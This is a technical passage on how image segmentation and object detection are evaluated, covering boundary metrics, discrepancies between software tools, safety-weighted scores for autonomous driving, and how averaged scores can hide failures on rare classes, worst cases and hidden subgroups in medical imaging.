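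The last row isn't a standard score, but it is easy to compute and separates the two cases clearly. Another solution is to calculate the full Hausdorff distance only along the part of the boundary where an error does harm, such as the kerb or the side of the tumour that faces the nerve. The evaluator then has to check by hand whether each large value comes from the system or from an annotation error, which is feasible for a few dozen cases but not for a benchmark of 100,000 images. None of these distances distinguishes a predicted edge that is too far in from one that is too far out, and the direction can matter more than the distance.

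### Thin structures

Nearly all the pixels in a blood vessel or a lane marking are at or near its boundary, so its Dice score depends heavily on its exact width. Consider a line 200 pixels long and three pixels wide. If a system marks it five pixels wide, Dice is 0.75. If a system gets the width right but leaves a 20-pixel break, Dice is 0.95, even though a surgeon following a vessel would prefer the line that is too thick.

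Centreline Dice compares each mask with the other's centreline, a path one pixel wide that runs down its middle:

centreline precision = share of the predicted centreline that lies inside the true mask

centreline recall = share of the true centreline that lies inside the predicted mask

Centreline Dice is the harmonic mean of these two shares, just as F1 is of ordinary precision and recall.

The thick line now scores 1.00 and the broken one 0.95. Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend centreline Dice for tubular structures, instead of ordinary Dice or alongside it. But the score falls only in proportion to the length of a break, so a vessel cut in half by a two-pixel break still scores 0.995. Where continuity matters, the evaluator should also count the separate pieces. The score also depends on the software that finds the centreline. Podobnik and Vrtovec (2025), in *MeshMetrics*, left centreline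 Dice out of their measuring tool because they knew of no robust algorithm for that step.

### Objects split in pieces or merged together

A very small boundary error can change how many objects there seem to be. *Rethinking Semantic Segmentation Evaluation for Explainability and Model Selection* (Zhang, Mehta and Caspi, 2021) discusses maps of pavements and crossings for pedestrians with disabilities, which have to show how many paths there are and how they connect. A few wrong pixels can join two pavements that have a road between them, while barely changing IoU.

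They count regions instead of pixels. A true region is split if two or more predicted regions overlap it. Their basic measure of splitting is

(split true regions × predicted regions involved in a split) / (all true regions × all predicted regions)

A bus that the system marks in three pieces scores (1 × 3) / (1 × 3) = 1, the worst value. A corresponding measure reverses the roles of the true and predicted regions to cover merged objects, such as three groups of people marked as one. Panoptic Quality falls in both cases, so it doesn't show which of the two errors a model tends to make.

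The basic measure doesn't distinguish between a bus split into three pieces and one split into ten, so the final splitting measure adds a penalty for repeated splits. In one of Zhang and colleagues' artificial examples, the prediction has an IoU of 0.84 but a splitting score of 0.99, close to the worst possible.

In the same examples, a system that finds nothing gets a perfect splitting score of 0 because it has no pieces to count. Adding a false alarm elsewhere in the image also improves the score, in one case from 0.46 to 0.32, because the extra region enlarges the denominator. The score is useful for explaining what went wrong with objects the system found, but only when reported alongside recall and a count of false alarms.

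### Setting the tolerance

NSD and Boundary IoU both require the evaluator to choose a distance. One way to choose it is to measure how much people disagree when they outline the same object. For Boundary IoU, Cheng and colleagues compared outlines that two experts had drawn independently. With a band of 2% of the image diagonal, about 15 pixels, the median score between the experts was above 0.9, so they adopted that width. They treat annotators' consistency as a lower limit on the width and suggest narrowing the band as models improve. That makes sense for a benchmark that has to keep distinguishing good models from better ones. In a safety test, the tolerance should depend on the harm an error could cause, for example on how close a tumour is to a nerve, and this doesn't change as models improve.

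The other source is the physical margin. Suppose a tumour lies 5 mm from a nerve and the patient's movement may use up 2 mm, which leaves a margin of 3 mm for errors in the outline. The annotated edge may itself be wrong by, say, 1 mm. A predicted edge within τ of the annotated one is then within τ + 1 mm of the real one, so the tolerance can be at most 2 mm. In general,

tolerance ≤ physical margin − annotation error

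Disagreement between annotators is only an estimate of annotation error, since two doctors trained in the same hospital may make the same mistake.

If the annotation error is as large as the margin, no tolerance can show that the system is safe. Raising the tolerance to the level of disagreement between annotators would produce a high NSD that is little evidence that the nerve is safe, while at a lower tolerance the NSD would mostly measure differences between annotators. The evaluator needs a better reference, for example from sharper scans, several annotators per case or surveyed kerb positions. Until there is one, the operator should add a safeguard, either driving further from the kerb or having a doctor check the side of the outline facing the nerve. Reporting the NSD between two human annotators at the same tolerance also helps, because it shows how much of the system's shortfall could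 be due to the annotations.

In a camera image, a fixed tolerance in pixels allows a larger physical error the farther away the object is. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, 10 centimetres across the camera's view covers ten pixels at a distance of 10 metres but two at 50 metres. A 15-pixel tolerance would allow an error of 75 centimetres at 50 metres. The evaluator should therefore convert the physical margin into pixels separately for each range of distances.

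Image resolution also limits how small the tolerance can be. Medical evaluators usually choose a tolerance of 1 to 3 mm, which is often close to the size of one voxel. Most software measures from one grid point to another, so only certain distances can occur, and NSD jumps whenever the tolerance passes one of them. Podobnik and Vrtovec found that NSD becomes stable only when the tolerance is several times the length of a voxel's shortest side.

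### Pairing overlap with boundary scores

Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend starting with an overlap score, usually Dice or IoU, unless the objects are consistently small and the annotations may be unreliable. They then generally add a boundary score, which depends on what the evaluator needs:

| Need | Boundary score |
|---|---|
| Allow for imprecise annotations | NSD |
| Register even slight contour errors, regardless of distance | Boundary IoU |
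| Penalise errors more the farther they are from the true edge | MASD |

They prefer MASD to the Hausdorff distance because it is less sensitive to outliers in the annotations. They also advise against distance scores when an image contains several objects of the same kind that the annotators haven't separated. If a system misses one of two people standing side by side, the software may measure from the missed person's outline to the neighbour's and report a small distance.

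Pairing an overlap score with a boundary score is sound, because the overlap score catches missing interior that the boundary score can overlook. But NSD and MASD both summarise the whole boundary, which makes the three-metre bulge look minor. Where a short gap can injure someone, the evaluator also needs a worst-case distance along the dangerous stretch.

### Different software, different distances

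Two evaluators who choose the same score and tolerance can still get different results from the same masks if they use different software. *Understanding implementation pitfalls of distance-based metrics for image segmentation* (Podobnik and Vrtovec, 2024) compared 11 open-source tools on 80 pairs of tumour outlines from mammograms and 1,559 pairs of organ outlines from head and neck scans. Ten of the tools gave nearly the same values for the plain Hausdorff distance. The eleventh, MISeval, gave different values because it doesn't account for pixel size.

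HD95 was much less consistent, partly because the tools define it differently. The table compares five of them with Google DeepMind's tool, which Podobnik and Vrtovec used as the reference. The reference tool takes the larger of the two directional percentiles and weights each boundary point by the length or area it represents.

| Tool | How it calculates HD95 | Largest understatement |
|---|---|---|
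| Metrics Reloaded, MONAI | Larger of the two percentiles, all points weighted equally | 85 mm |
| MedPy, seg-metrics | One percentile from both sets of distances pooled | 117 mm |
| Plastimatch | Average of the two percentiles | 115 mm |

These are the most extreme cases. On the head and neck scans, the average difference for each of the five tools was below 2 mm. But researchers often treat a 0.3 mm improvement in an average surface distance as meaningful, and Podobnik and Vrtovec found that switching tools could produce a statistically significant apparent improvement on identical masks. For NSD with a 2 mm tolerance, results ranged from 37.5 percentage points below the reference to 51.6 above it.

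Podobnik and Vrtovec built *MeshMetrics* to try to fix this. The tool divides each mask's boundary into short line segments or small triangles, measures the distance from the centre of each one to the other surface, and weights that distance by the size of the segment or triangle. With 2 mm voxels and a 2 mm tolerance, Google DeepMind's NSD was on average 3.6 points higher than the new tool's, and in one case 18.6 points higher. Podobnik and Vrtovec used their own tool as the reference, so these differences aren't independent proof of its accuracy. The mathematical argument for the tool is that its results approach the exact distances as the segments get smaller, whereas results calculated on grid points generally do not.

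The most dangerous disagreement between tools is over how to score empty masks. If a system misses a tumour completely, its mask has no boundary to measure from. Some tools return infinity or an error message, and others return "not a number", which an averaging script may skip. The tool seg-metrics returns a Hausdorff distance of 0 mm, the same as for a perfect outline. Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend substituting the worst possible value, such as the length of the image diagonal.

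An evaluator can catch several of these faults in a few minutes by running the tool on masks with known answers. If pixels are 0.5 mm wide, the Hausdorff distance between a square and a copy shifted by two pixels should be 1 mm. If the tool returns 2, it has ignored the pixel size. If it returns 0 for an empty prediction, it will count a missed tumour as a perfect result.

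## Weighting errors by their consequences

For a car, predicting an object's edge too far away is usually more dangerous than predicting it too near by the same amount, but boundary distances treat both errors alike. Suppose a truck occupies the road from 10 to 14 metres ahead. One prediction places it at 9 to 13 metres and another at 11 to 15. Each box overlaps the truck by three metres, out of the five that the box and truck cover together, so both have an IoU of 0.6. The first box makes the car brake a metre early, while the second leads the planner (the software that chooses the car's path) to treat the nearest metre of the truck as free road.

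Mean average precision (mAP), the standard score for object detectors, doesn't separate the two boxes either. The evaluator goes through a detector's boxes in order of decreasing confidence and counts each one as a true positive if it is close enough to a true object that hasn't already been matched to an earlier box. This produces a precision-recall curve for each class, and mAP is the average area under these curves. "Close enough" usually means that the IoU is above a cut-off or that the distance between the two centres is below a cut-off. Both boxes are one metre off centre, so with any such cut-off, either both pass or both fail.

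Some researchers have therefore designed metrics that weight errors by their likely consequences. They differ mainly in where the weights come from.

### Penalties for confusing classes

IDD-AW is a set of 5,000 Indian street images taken in rain, fog, snow and low light. Shaik, Malreddy and colleagues (2023), in *IDD-AW*, published it together with Safe mIoU, a score that depends on what the system mistook an object for. The 30 labels form a tree with four levels, in which similar labels share a branch. The distance between two labels is half the number of steps on the path between them. For an important class c, such as a vehicle,

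safe IoU of c = IoU of c − sum over wrong labels s of [(distance from c to s) / 4 × (pixels of c labelled s) / (union of true and predicted c)]

Suppose a system correctly labels 80 of a truck's 100 pixels and labels no other pixels "truck". The IoU is 0.80. If it labels the other 20 pixels "bus", which is at distance 1, the safe IoU is 0.80 − 1/4 × 0.20 = 0.75. If the object is instead a motorcycle and the system labels the 20 pixels "sidewalk", which is at distance 3, the safe IoU is 0.80 − 3/4 × 0.20 = 0.65. For unimportant classes, such as sky, the only penalty is for pixels that the system assigns to an important class. Safe mIoU is the average safe IoU over all classes, and it can be negative.

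A network with an mIoU of 64% on IDD-AW had a Safe mIoU of 51%. Shaik and colleagues take the drop as a sign of hidden danger, but Safe mIoU only subtracts from mIoU, so any imperfect network is likely to score lower. Comparing the drops is more informative. The score for trucks fell from 74% to 68%, while the score for bicycles fell from 5% to −22%. For networks trained and tested on one kind of weather, the average score fell by 16 points in rain and 25 in snow.

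The tree measures how similar two labels are in meaning, which is only a rough guide to harm. The distance is the same whether the system labels a motorcycle "sidewalk" or a sidewalk "motorcycle", although only the first error hides something the car could hit. The distances themselves are also open to dispute. Shaik and colleagues give the distance between "person" and "rider" as 1 in their text and 2 in a caption.

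### Location and clustering of wrong pixels

Class penalties don't distinguish 200 wrong pixels scattered over an image from 200 wrong pixels in one place. In *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, Cheng, Knoll and Liao (2021) propose a test that does, and that labels each image "safe" or "unsafe". In their experiment, the test had three steps.

1. Ignore errors outside a critical region at the bottom centre of the image, 70% of its height and 60% of its width.
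2. Ignore an error on the edge of an object if the predicted label is the correct one for the other side of the edge.
3. Slide squares of 20 × 20 pixels and larger over the remaining errors, and report "unsafe" if at least half the pixels in any square are wrong.

Larger squares are needed because errors can be too sparse to make any small square fail but dense enough to make a larger one fail. If the four corners of a 3 × 3 square are wrong, every 2 × 2 square inside it is 25% wrong, but the whole is 44% wrong. Trying every size would be slow, so the software works from large to small and skips sizes that can't fail. For example, 10,000 wrong pixels can't fill half of a 142 × 142 square, so it starts at 141. If no square of that size contains more than 1,000 errors, it tries 44 next.

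Cheng and colleagues ran the test on a network's output for two Cityscapes images. The output with a pixel accuracy of 0.86 was rated unsafe, and the one with 0.84 was rated safe. This shows that the output with higher pixel accuracy can get the worse safety rating, but not how often that happens or whether the output rated unsafe would have caused a crash.

The verdict also depends heavily on the settings. The distant pedestrians in the planted-error test were 10 pixels wide and 40 high. If a system labels one of them "road", the second step ignores the error in the pedestrian's outermost pixels. The remaining strip is 8 pixels wide and can fill at most 160 of the 400 pixels in a 20 × 20 square, so the image passes as safe. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a camera whose 1,080 rows of pixels cover 10 metres at a distance of 50 metres. In its images, a person half a metre wide would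 shrink to 10 pixels only at about 270 metres. In a coarser image, a person that small could be within braking distance. An evaluator therefore has to work out the size of the smallest square from the camera and the speed of the car.

### Weights for relevance to driving

A verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" gives no credit for partial improvement. Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues, in *What Does Really Count?*, keep the familiar IoU formula but multiply each wrong pixel by a weight w:

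weighted IoU = correct pixels / (correct pixels + sum of the weights of the wrong pixels)

With 600 correct pixels and 400 wrong ones, the ordinary IoU is 0.60. Giving every wrong pixel a weight of 2 lowers the score to 600 / 1,400 = 0.43, and a weight of 0.5 raises it to 600 / 800 = 0.75.

A pixel's weight combines five criteria: how many people are nearby, how uncertain the network's prediction is, how unusual the predicted class is in that part of the image, how soon a car at 50 km/h would reach the spot, and how much damage the confusion could do. To estimate the damage, Breitenstein and colleagues sort labels into four groups and derive costs in dollars from the severity of injuries. Mistaking a person for drivable road has the highest cost, followed by mistaking a car for road.

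They tested the score by taking a network's output for one image and relabelling part of a nearby person as "road". The altered output had an mIoU of 60.7%, close to the 61.5% of an average image, and a weighted mIoU of 56.0%. But they don't give the two scores for the original output, which a planted-error test needs, so some of the gap between mIoU and weighted mIoU may come from other errors in the same image.

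The second criterion gives a wrong pixel a high weight where the network is unsure and a low weight where it is confident, so the score penalizes a network only lightly for confidently labeling a pedestrian as road. This is worrying because a planner is least likely to be cautious when the network is confident. The weights also change from one network to another, which makes the scores hard to compare. Breitenstein and colleagues mainly want to find unusual images that cause a network trouble, and its uncertainty is useful for that purpose. An evaluator who compares networks should base the weights only on the scene and the type of confusion.

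### Covering the near side of an object

None of these scores settles the truck example, where the class is right but the position is slightly wrong. *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) starts from two requirements. The predicted box must cover the whole object as seen from the car, and it must be no farther away than the object. Neither is enough alone. For example, a box twice as far away and twice as large as the truck would meet the first requirement but fail the second. The box doesn't have to contain the truck, because a car that stays clear of the near side won't reach the far side.

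Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, describe the resulting score, USC (uncompromising spatial constraints), as a product:

USC = IoGT × ADR

IoGT (intersection over ground truth) is the share of the object's outline in the camera view that the predicted outline covers. ADR (average distance ratio) compares the true and predicted distances of three points on the near side: the closest point and the two visible outer corners. For each point, the evaluator takes the smaller of 1 and (true distance / predicted distance), and ADR is the geometric mean of the three results. The formula printed in the 2026 paper takes the larger instead, which contradicts the paper's description and would remove the penalty for a box that is too far away.

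Suppose the truck is straight ahead, 2.5 metres wide and 3 metres high, and the camera is at half the truck's height. The box that starts at 11 metres looks 10/11 as wide and 10/11 as high as the truck, so IoGT is (10/11)² = 0.83. ADR is 0.91, and USC is 0.75. The box that starts at 9 metres covers the truck and is nearer, so it scores 1.

EC-IoU (ego-centric IoU) compares the boxes from above and gives more weight to the parts of the object that are closer to the car. The weight of each part of the true object is

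(distance to the object's centre / distance to the part)^α

and the score is

EC-IoU = weighted shared area / (weighted true area + predicted area outside the object)

With α = 2, the near end of the truck has a weight of (12/10)² = 1.44 and the far end 0.73. The table represents the truck as a line to keep the EC-IoU calculation simple, and adds a third box that is much too near.

| Predicted position | 9 to 13 m | 11 to 15 m | 7 to 11 m |
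|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Error of the centre | 1 m | 1 m | 3 m |
| USC | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| EC-IoU, α = 2 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| EC-IoU, α = 4 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

Both scores separate the first two boxes. USC rates the third box as highly as the first, even though the third could make the car brake hard for no reason. EC-IoU gives the third box a low score.

Liao and colleagues applied EC-IoU to cars that also receive data from sensors at a road junction. With laser scanners alone, the roadside data raised mAP for the objects visible from the car from 57.0% to 67.5%. When they used EC-IoU instead of IoU to decide which boxes matched, the roadside data raised mAP only from 55.1% to 55.8%. The gain nearly disappeared because the combined system, despite having fewer false alarms, tended to place vehicles slightly too far from the car.

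Both scores apply to single frames, but a sequence of individually safe boxes can still be dangerous. Suppose the truck stays 10 metres ahead, but the detector places it at 9 metres in one frame and 10 metres in the next, a tenth of a second later. Both boxes get a full USC score, but a simple tracker would estimate that the truck is pulling away at 10 metres per second. Liao and colleagues acknowledged this problem in 2022, but their requirement does not cover it.

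### Speed and the risk of a collision

A box that is a metre too far away matters more at 80 km/h than at walking pace. The comprehensive safety metric of Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, takes speed into account. It starts with a score for the accuracy of detection and tracking. The evaluator then predicts where everyone will be while the car brakes, and looks for undetected road users who would come closer than a safe distance. The worst of these misses determines a factor that multiplies the score:

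- 0.9 if a collision would have almost no effect
- 0.75 if it could cause minor injuries
- 0.5 if it could cause serious injuries
- 0 if it would probably kill somebody.

Volk and colleagues demonstrate this on a street scene in which the detector found five of nine road users and raised no false alarms, giving 100% precision and 56% recall. The final score was 0 because one of the missed road users was a cyclist in the path of the car. The researchers had increased the speeds in the recording to produce the collision.

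The metric can also change which detector looks best. In a simulated motorway scene, the networks YOLOv3 and RRC found 23% and 4% of the objects respectively, but RRC had the higher safety score (0.19 against 0.14). Volk and colleagues explain that RRC detected more of the objects the car could have hit. Both scores are in the lowest of the metric's five bands, which indicates a high risk of death, so neither network was fit for that road.

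A score that drops to zero after one fatal miss doesn't get any worse after a second. EPSM, a later metric from the same research group, combines the misses instead. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, multiply two numbers for each missed object. Its criticality depends mostly on the time to a collision and falls from about 0.99 at one second to 0.01 at four. Its severity comes from statistical models of real accidents. The score for objects is

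1 − (16 × worst miss + 4 × second-worst miss + other misses) / (the corresponding criticalities, weighted in the same way)

Suppose the detector misses a car with a criticality of 1 and a severity of 0.9. If no other object is critical, the score is 1 − 0.9 = 0.10. If the detector also finds four other objects that are just as critical, they add only to the denominator, and the score rises to 1 − 14.4/23 = 0.37. A plain average over the five objects would give 0.82, so the extra weight on the worst miss keeps the score much lower, but correct detections can still offset part of the penalty.

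In one simulated junction, a detector missed a car approaching from the left. Over 28 frames, the object score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 as the crash came closer, while F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. The formula therefore responds to the danger it was built to measure. Gamerdinger and colleagues used simulated sensors and didn't compare their scores with the collision rates of different detectors, so the example can't show whether a car with a higher score crashes less often.

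### Scores and simulated collisions

A stronger test is to let a simulated car drive with each of several detectors and check which score best predicts how often it crashes. Liao and colleagues did this for USC. They compared mAP, the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) and two scores of their own, mAUSC and NDS-USC. NDS combines mAP with average errors in the position, size and other properties of the boxes. mAUSC is USC averaged over the detected objects of each class and then over the classes, and NDS-USC is the average of NDS and mAUSC.

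| Score | Absolute correlation with the collision rate |
|---|---|
| mAP | 0.699 |
| NDS | 0.806 |
| mAUSC | 0.814 |
| NDS-USC | 0.925 |

Squaring the correlations shows that differences in mAP account for about 49% of the variation in collision rates, and differences in NDS-USC for about 86%. On its own, mAUSC correlates with collision rates only slightly better than NDS does. It averages only over detected objects, so missed objects don't lower it, but they do lower NDS. The combination probably works better because each metric measures errors that the other doesn't.

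The 2026 paper doesn't give the number of detectors behind these correlations. If there were ten, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.71 to 0.98 for NDS-USC and from 0.12 to 0.92 for mAP. With intervals that wide, another set of detectors could easily change the ranking of the scores.

Liao and colleagues also used EC-IoU to train SparseDrive, a driving system that learns detection and planning together. The table gives averages over ten training runs. A collision here means the planned path crosses the position of another road user in nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives.

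| Training | NDS | EC-IoU | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.4% | 42.5% | 0.111% |
| With EC-IoU, α = 2 | 51.7% | 43.2% | 0.086% |
| With EC-IoU, α = 4 | 51.5% | 43.3% | 0.078% |

A developer who chose by NDS would have picked the version with the most collisions. The collision rate fell by 30% while NDS fell by about one point, and the average distance from the human driver's path grew by only a centimetre. This is better evidence than a correlation, because only the training objective changed. But the paper doesn't report how much the ten runs varied, and collisions were so rare that chance could explain part of the difference. Recorded road users also can't react to the car.

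In the same paper, Liao and colleagues go much further than this evidence, estimating that roadside sensors would reduce collisions at a junction from 5.5 to 2.7 a year. To convert points of score into crashes, they assume a correlation of 0.8 between the detection score and collisions and multiply it by the ratio of two standard deviations. The standard deviation for collisions describes random variation from year to year, so it doesn't measure how much crashes depend on the quality of detection. They acknowledge that the estimate relies on strong assumptions. Even a score that ranks detectors correctly doesn't show how many injuries each additional point would prevent.

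### Displacement scores in rare scenes

Developers often score a driving planner by its average displacement error, the average distance between its planned path and the path an expert driver took. This metric penalises a one-metre deviation towards a cyclist no more than a one-metre deviation away from the cyclist.

*Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) checked this score against human judgment in 151 unusual driving scenes. People decided whether each planned path added a threat compared with the expert's path. AI models and human reviewers then sorted the threats into 32 types based on California's driver handbook.

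| Planner | Average displacement error | Scenes with an added threat | Scenes with an added collision threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 65% | 17% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 53% | 16% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% | 9% |

The planner closest to the expert added the most threats, and the one farthest away added the fewest. Many of the threats concern poor driving quality in general, but the planners rank in the same order on collision threats alone. An existing score based on human ratings of the paths did no better. Of the highest-rated paths, 40% still added a threat.

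Three planners are too few to conclude that a lower displacement error makes driving more dangerous. Within a single planner's results, larger errors went with more threats, so the score is somewhat useful for finding that planner's bad scenes. It was much less reliable for comparing planners, which is its main use in benchmarks.

Sun and colleagues propose a new metric, the share of scenes without an added threat. In support, they note that two planners shared 73% of their failures under this metric, compared with 56% of their worst tenth of scenes by displacement and 25% by human rating. The comparison isn't fair, because the threat labels select about half of all scenes and larger sets overlap more. Using the worst half of scenes for the other two scores raises the overlap to 61% for displacement and 70% for ratings. The overlap for threats is 73% or 58%, depending on which planner's failures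 are the denominator.

The labels are fairly consistent but depend on training. Three of the project's researchers agreed in 79% of cases, and two outside annotators were less consistent. An untrained panel might therefore produce a different ranking.

### Objections and replies

Critics of weighted metrics can point out that the weights contain moral judgments on which people, including the metrics' designers, disagree. Liao and colleagues argued in 2022 that no class of object should count more than another, since a car should avoid hitting anything. Breitenstein and colleagues penalize overlooking people most, but add that no cost matrix is generally accepted. In EPSM, the severity of hitting a pedestrian depends on the pedestrian's age. At 50 km/h, its accident model gives a 3% chance of death for a 30-year-old and 29% for an 80-year-old, so missing the older person lowers the score more.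 This reflects injury risk accurately, but many people would object to a test that values detecting one pedestrian over another. The verbal labels vary too. A score of 0.5 is "good" in the comprehensive safety metric and "bad" in EPSM, although both descriptions mention a low probability of minor injuries.

Unweighted scores also contain judgments. Counting every pixel equally can give one truck as much weight as hundreds of distant children, a ratio nobody chose on purpose. Explicit weights are at least open to challenge. As with the cost ratios for thresholds, an evaluator can also try several sets of weights to see whether disagreement about them affects the choice of model.

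Composite scores have a different problem, because they let a good result in one area offset a hazard in another. EPSM combines the object score with a score for detecting lanes. Its formula gives more weight to the worse of the two, but perfect lane detection still raises an object score of 0.04 to a combined 0.16, even though a car that misses a crossing vehicle is no safer for seeing the lane markings well. EPSM adds a further bonus if the missed object is in a neighbouring lane. In NDS-USC, a one-point gain in NDS exactly offsets a one-point loss in mAUSC. Evaluators can largely avoid this problem by publishing the parts separately and setting a minimum for each, although a single number is convenient for ranking.

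Saturation is a limitation of USC. Once a box covers the object and is near enough, its score cannot improve, so two detectors may tie even if one places its boxes much more accurately. A developer who trained a detector on USC alone could also end up with one that places boxes directly in front of the car, so the car would never move. Liao and colleagues said from the start that USC should complement accuracy scores. EC-IoU partly remedies saturation because it keeps rewarding a closer fit. Saturation does no harm when checking a pass/fail safety requirement, because a box only has to meet the requirement.

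It is also unclear how well a score for one car applies to another. Some researchers measure detection errors by how much they change the output of a particular planner. This comes close to measuring actual harm, but an error that would make one planner crash may not affect another that keeps a wide margin. Sun and colleagues found that any two of the five planners they tested in the same simulator shared only 17% to 44% of their worst failures. Geometric scores such as USC don't need a planner, but they also make assumptions about driving. USC assumes that a box placed too near the car is harmless, which may be wrong on a motorway, where sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. Evaluators should test with the planner the car will use, or with several if they don't know which one that is.

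The most serious weakness of these metrics is the evidence for them. Their designers ran all the tests described here, and the collisions were either simulated or overlaps with recorded traffic. Designers who choose the detectors, scenes and settings can unintentionally make their own metric look good. Real crashes are too rare to compare many detectors, but near misses and emergency braking are more common. A convincing test would fix the weights in advance, have an outside group score a set of detectors, and check whether the scores predict such events in cars the designers had never used.

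## Replacing averages with results for classes, groups and worst cases

A metric can count the right errors with the right weights and still hide a failure once an evaluator averages it. Suppose a network for street scenes distinguishes 20 classes. Its IoU is 0.90 on nineteen of them and 0.10 on "rider", the class for people on bicycles and motorcycles. The mean is

(19 × 0.90 + 0.10) / 20 = 0.86

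A second network with an IoU of 0.85 on every class has a mean of 0.85, so it ranks below the first, even though it finds riders and the first network barely does. The IoU values are all sound, and only averaging them hides the failure. The simplest remedy is to print the 20 class values next to the mean.

### Three ways to average over classes

A pooled score adds up the counts for all classes and then applies the formula once. A class-averaged score applies the formula to each class and gives every class the same weight. A frequency-weighted score also starts from the separate classes, but weights each by its share of the cases:

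weighted F1 = sum over classes of (share of cases × F1 of the class)

A weighted average that weights each class by its size gives common classes more influence, although its name may suggest a correction for rare ones. Suppose a robot's camera takes 1,000 images, 50 of which show a dangerous scene. One system labels every image "safe". Another finds 25 of the dangerous scenes and raises 25 false alarms.

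| | Always "safe" | Finds half the danger |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for "safe" | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| F1 for "dangerous" | 0 | 0.50 |
| Pooled F1 (here equal to accuracy) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Class-averaged F1 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Recall of dangerous scenes | 0% | 50% |

Weighted F1 gives 95% of the weight to the safe scenes, so a system that detects no dangerous scenes still scores 0.93. Class averaging shows the difference much better here, but with 20 classes, each class contributes only a twentieth of the average, as the rider example shows.

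Rudas and Kuzmenko (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?*, reported separate results for the class that matters most, high danger. They sorted 1,243 images from a robot's camera into four levels of danger by how close people were. High danger was the rarest level, at 17.9%. They then asked three small vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to sort the same images. The table gives the results before any extra training, averaged over three prompts.

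| Model | Accuracy | Weighted F1 | Recall for high danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL | 30.4% | 0.228 | 2.6% |
| SmolVLM | 28.8% | 0.212 | 1.6% |
| Qwen | 28.0% | 0.219 | 39.5% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 0.25 | 25% |

InternVL has the best accuracy and weighted F1 of the three models, but it misses 97% of the high-danger scenes. The ranking of prompts also depends on the metric. The simplest prompt had the highest weighted F1 (0.303, against 0.249 for the most elaborate one), but the most elaborate prompt had much higher recall for high-danger scenes (32% against 12%).

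Recall for one class should still be reported with a count of false alarms. With extra training and the elaborate prompt, Qwen reached a recall of 79%, but Rudas and Kuzmenko describe its precision as very low and don't consider the model proven fit for a robot. Overall, none of the three models was much better than guessing. The study is therefore a good demonstration of how scores can conflict, but it doesn't help anyone choose a usable model and provides little evidence about larger ones.

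### Averaging over images and scoring the worst ones

The same problem arises when an evaluator averages over images. The order of averaging matters in fine-grained mean IoU, the per-image scoring that Wang and colleagues advocate. Suppose "road" appears in all 100 images with an IoU of 0.95, and "rider" appears in ten of them with an IoU of 0.05.

- If the evaluator averages over the classes in each image first, 90 images score 0.95 and ten score 0.50, so the mean is 0.905.
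- If the evaluator averages over the images for each class first, road scores 0.95 and rider 0.05, so the mean is 0.50.

Wang and colleagues recommend the second order for most uses, because the first favours classes that appear in many images. But the first order gives each image a single score, which makes it easy to find and inspect the bad images.

For a worst-case score, the evaluator sorts the images that contain a class by their IoU and averages only the lowest q%. Wang and colleagues also combine ten of these averages, for q = 10, 20 and so on up to 100, into one number. The worst tenth of the images is included in all ten averages and the best tenth only in the last, so the worst tenth gets 29% of the weight in the combined score and the best tenth gets 1%.

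These changes hardly affected which networks looked best. Wang and colleagues ranked fifteen networks over ten datasets, and the two orders of averaging produced the same ranking. Pooling each class's pixels over the whole dataset changed the ranking only slightly. But UNet dropped noticeably when only the worst 5% of images counted, and UPerNet-ConvNeXt, which usually scored highest, scored below two other networks on many worst-case metrics.

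The usual mean IoU was a fair guide to which network was better in general, but not to how badly a network could fail. On the PASCAL Context dataset, class-averaged scores ranged from 46% to 60%, while every network scored 0% on the worst 1% of images. Those zeros can't help a developer choose between networks, and some may come from mislabelled images. If a class appears in only 100 images, the worst 1% is a single image. For small datasets, Wang and colleagues suggest using the worst 5% or more.

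### Subgroups that nobody labelled

Results for each class can miss a failure that affects only part of a class. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) described this problem in a network for detecting pneumothorax on chest X-rays. Pneumothorax is air around the lung, and it can be fatal if untreated. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray.

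| Pneumothorax cases | AUROC | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | not given |
| With a chest drain (80% of cases) | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a chest drain (20% of cases) | 0.77 | 60% |

The network did best on patients whom doctors had already treated and worst on those who still needed help. The overall figure hides this because most of the test cases had drains. (If all three AUROCs used the same harmless scans, the overall value would be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91, so the sets of scans probably differed somewhat. That doesn't explain away the gap between 0.94 and 0.77.)

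Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call such unrecognised subsets hidden stratification, and they tried three ways of finding them:

- A specialist can list the important subgroups in advance and label the test cases. In a hip-fracture test with an overall recall of 98.1%, this revealed a recall of 90.0% for subtle fractures. It works only for subgroups that the specialist thinks of.
- A specialist can look through the system's errors for a pattern. This is how a radiologist noticed the missing drains, but an auditor can easily overlook a rare subgroup.
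- Software can group cases that look similar to the network and report groups with many errors. On the chest X-rays, 17% of the cases in the high-error group had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error group. On X-rays of limbs, the software barely separated the known subgroups.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out a structural weakness in the third method. Training teaches a network to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences in how a scanner produces an image. If that variation causes errors, the network's internal representation may not contain enough information about it to separate the cases the network gets wrong from those it gets right. Hospital records don't solve the problem, because they often omit such details.

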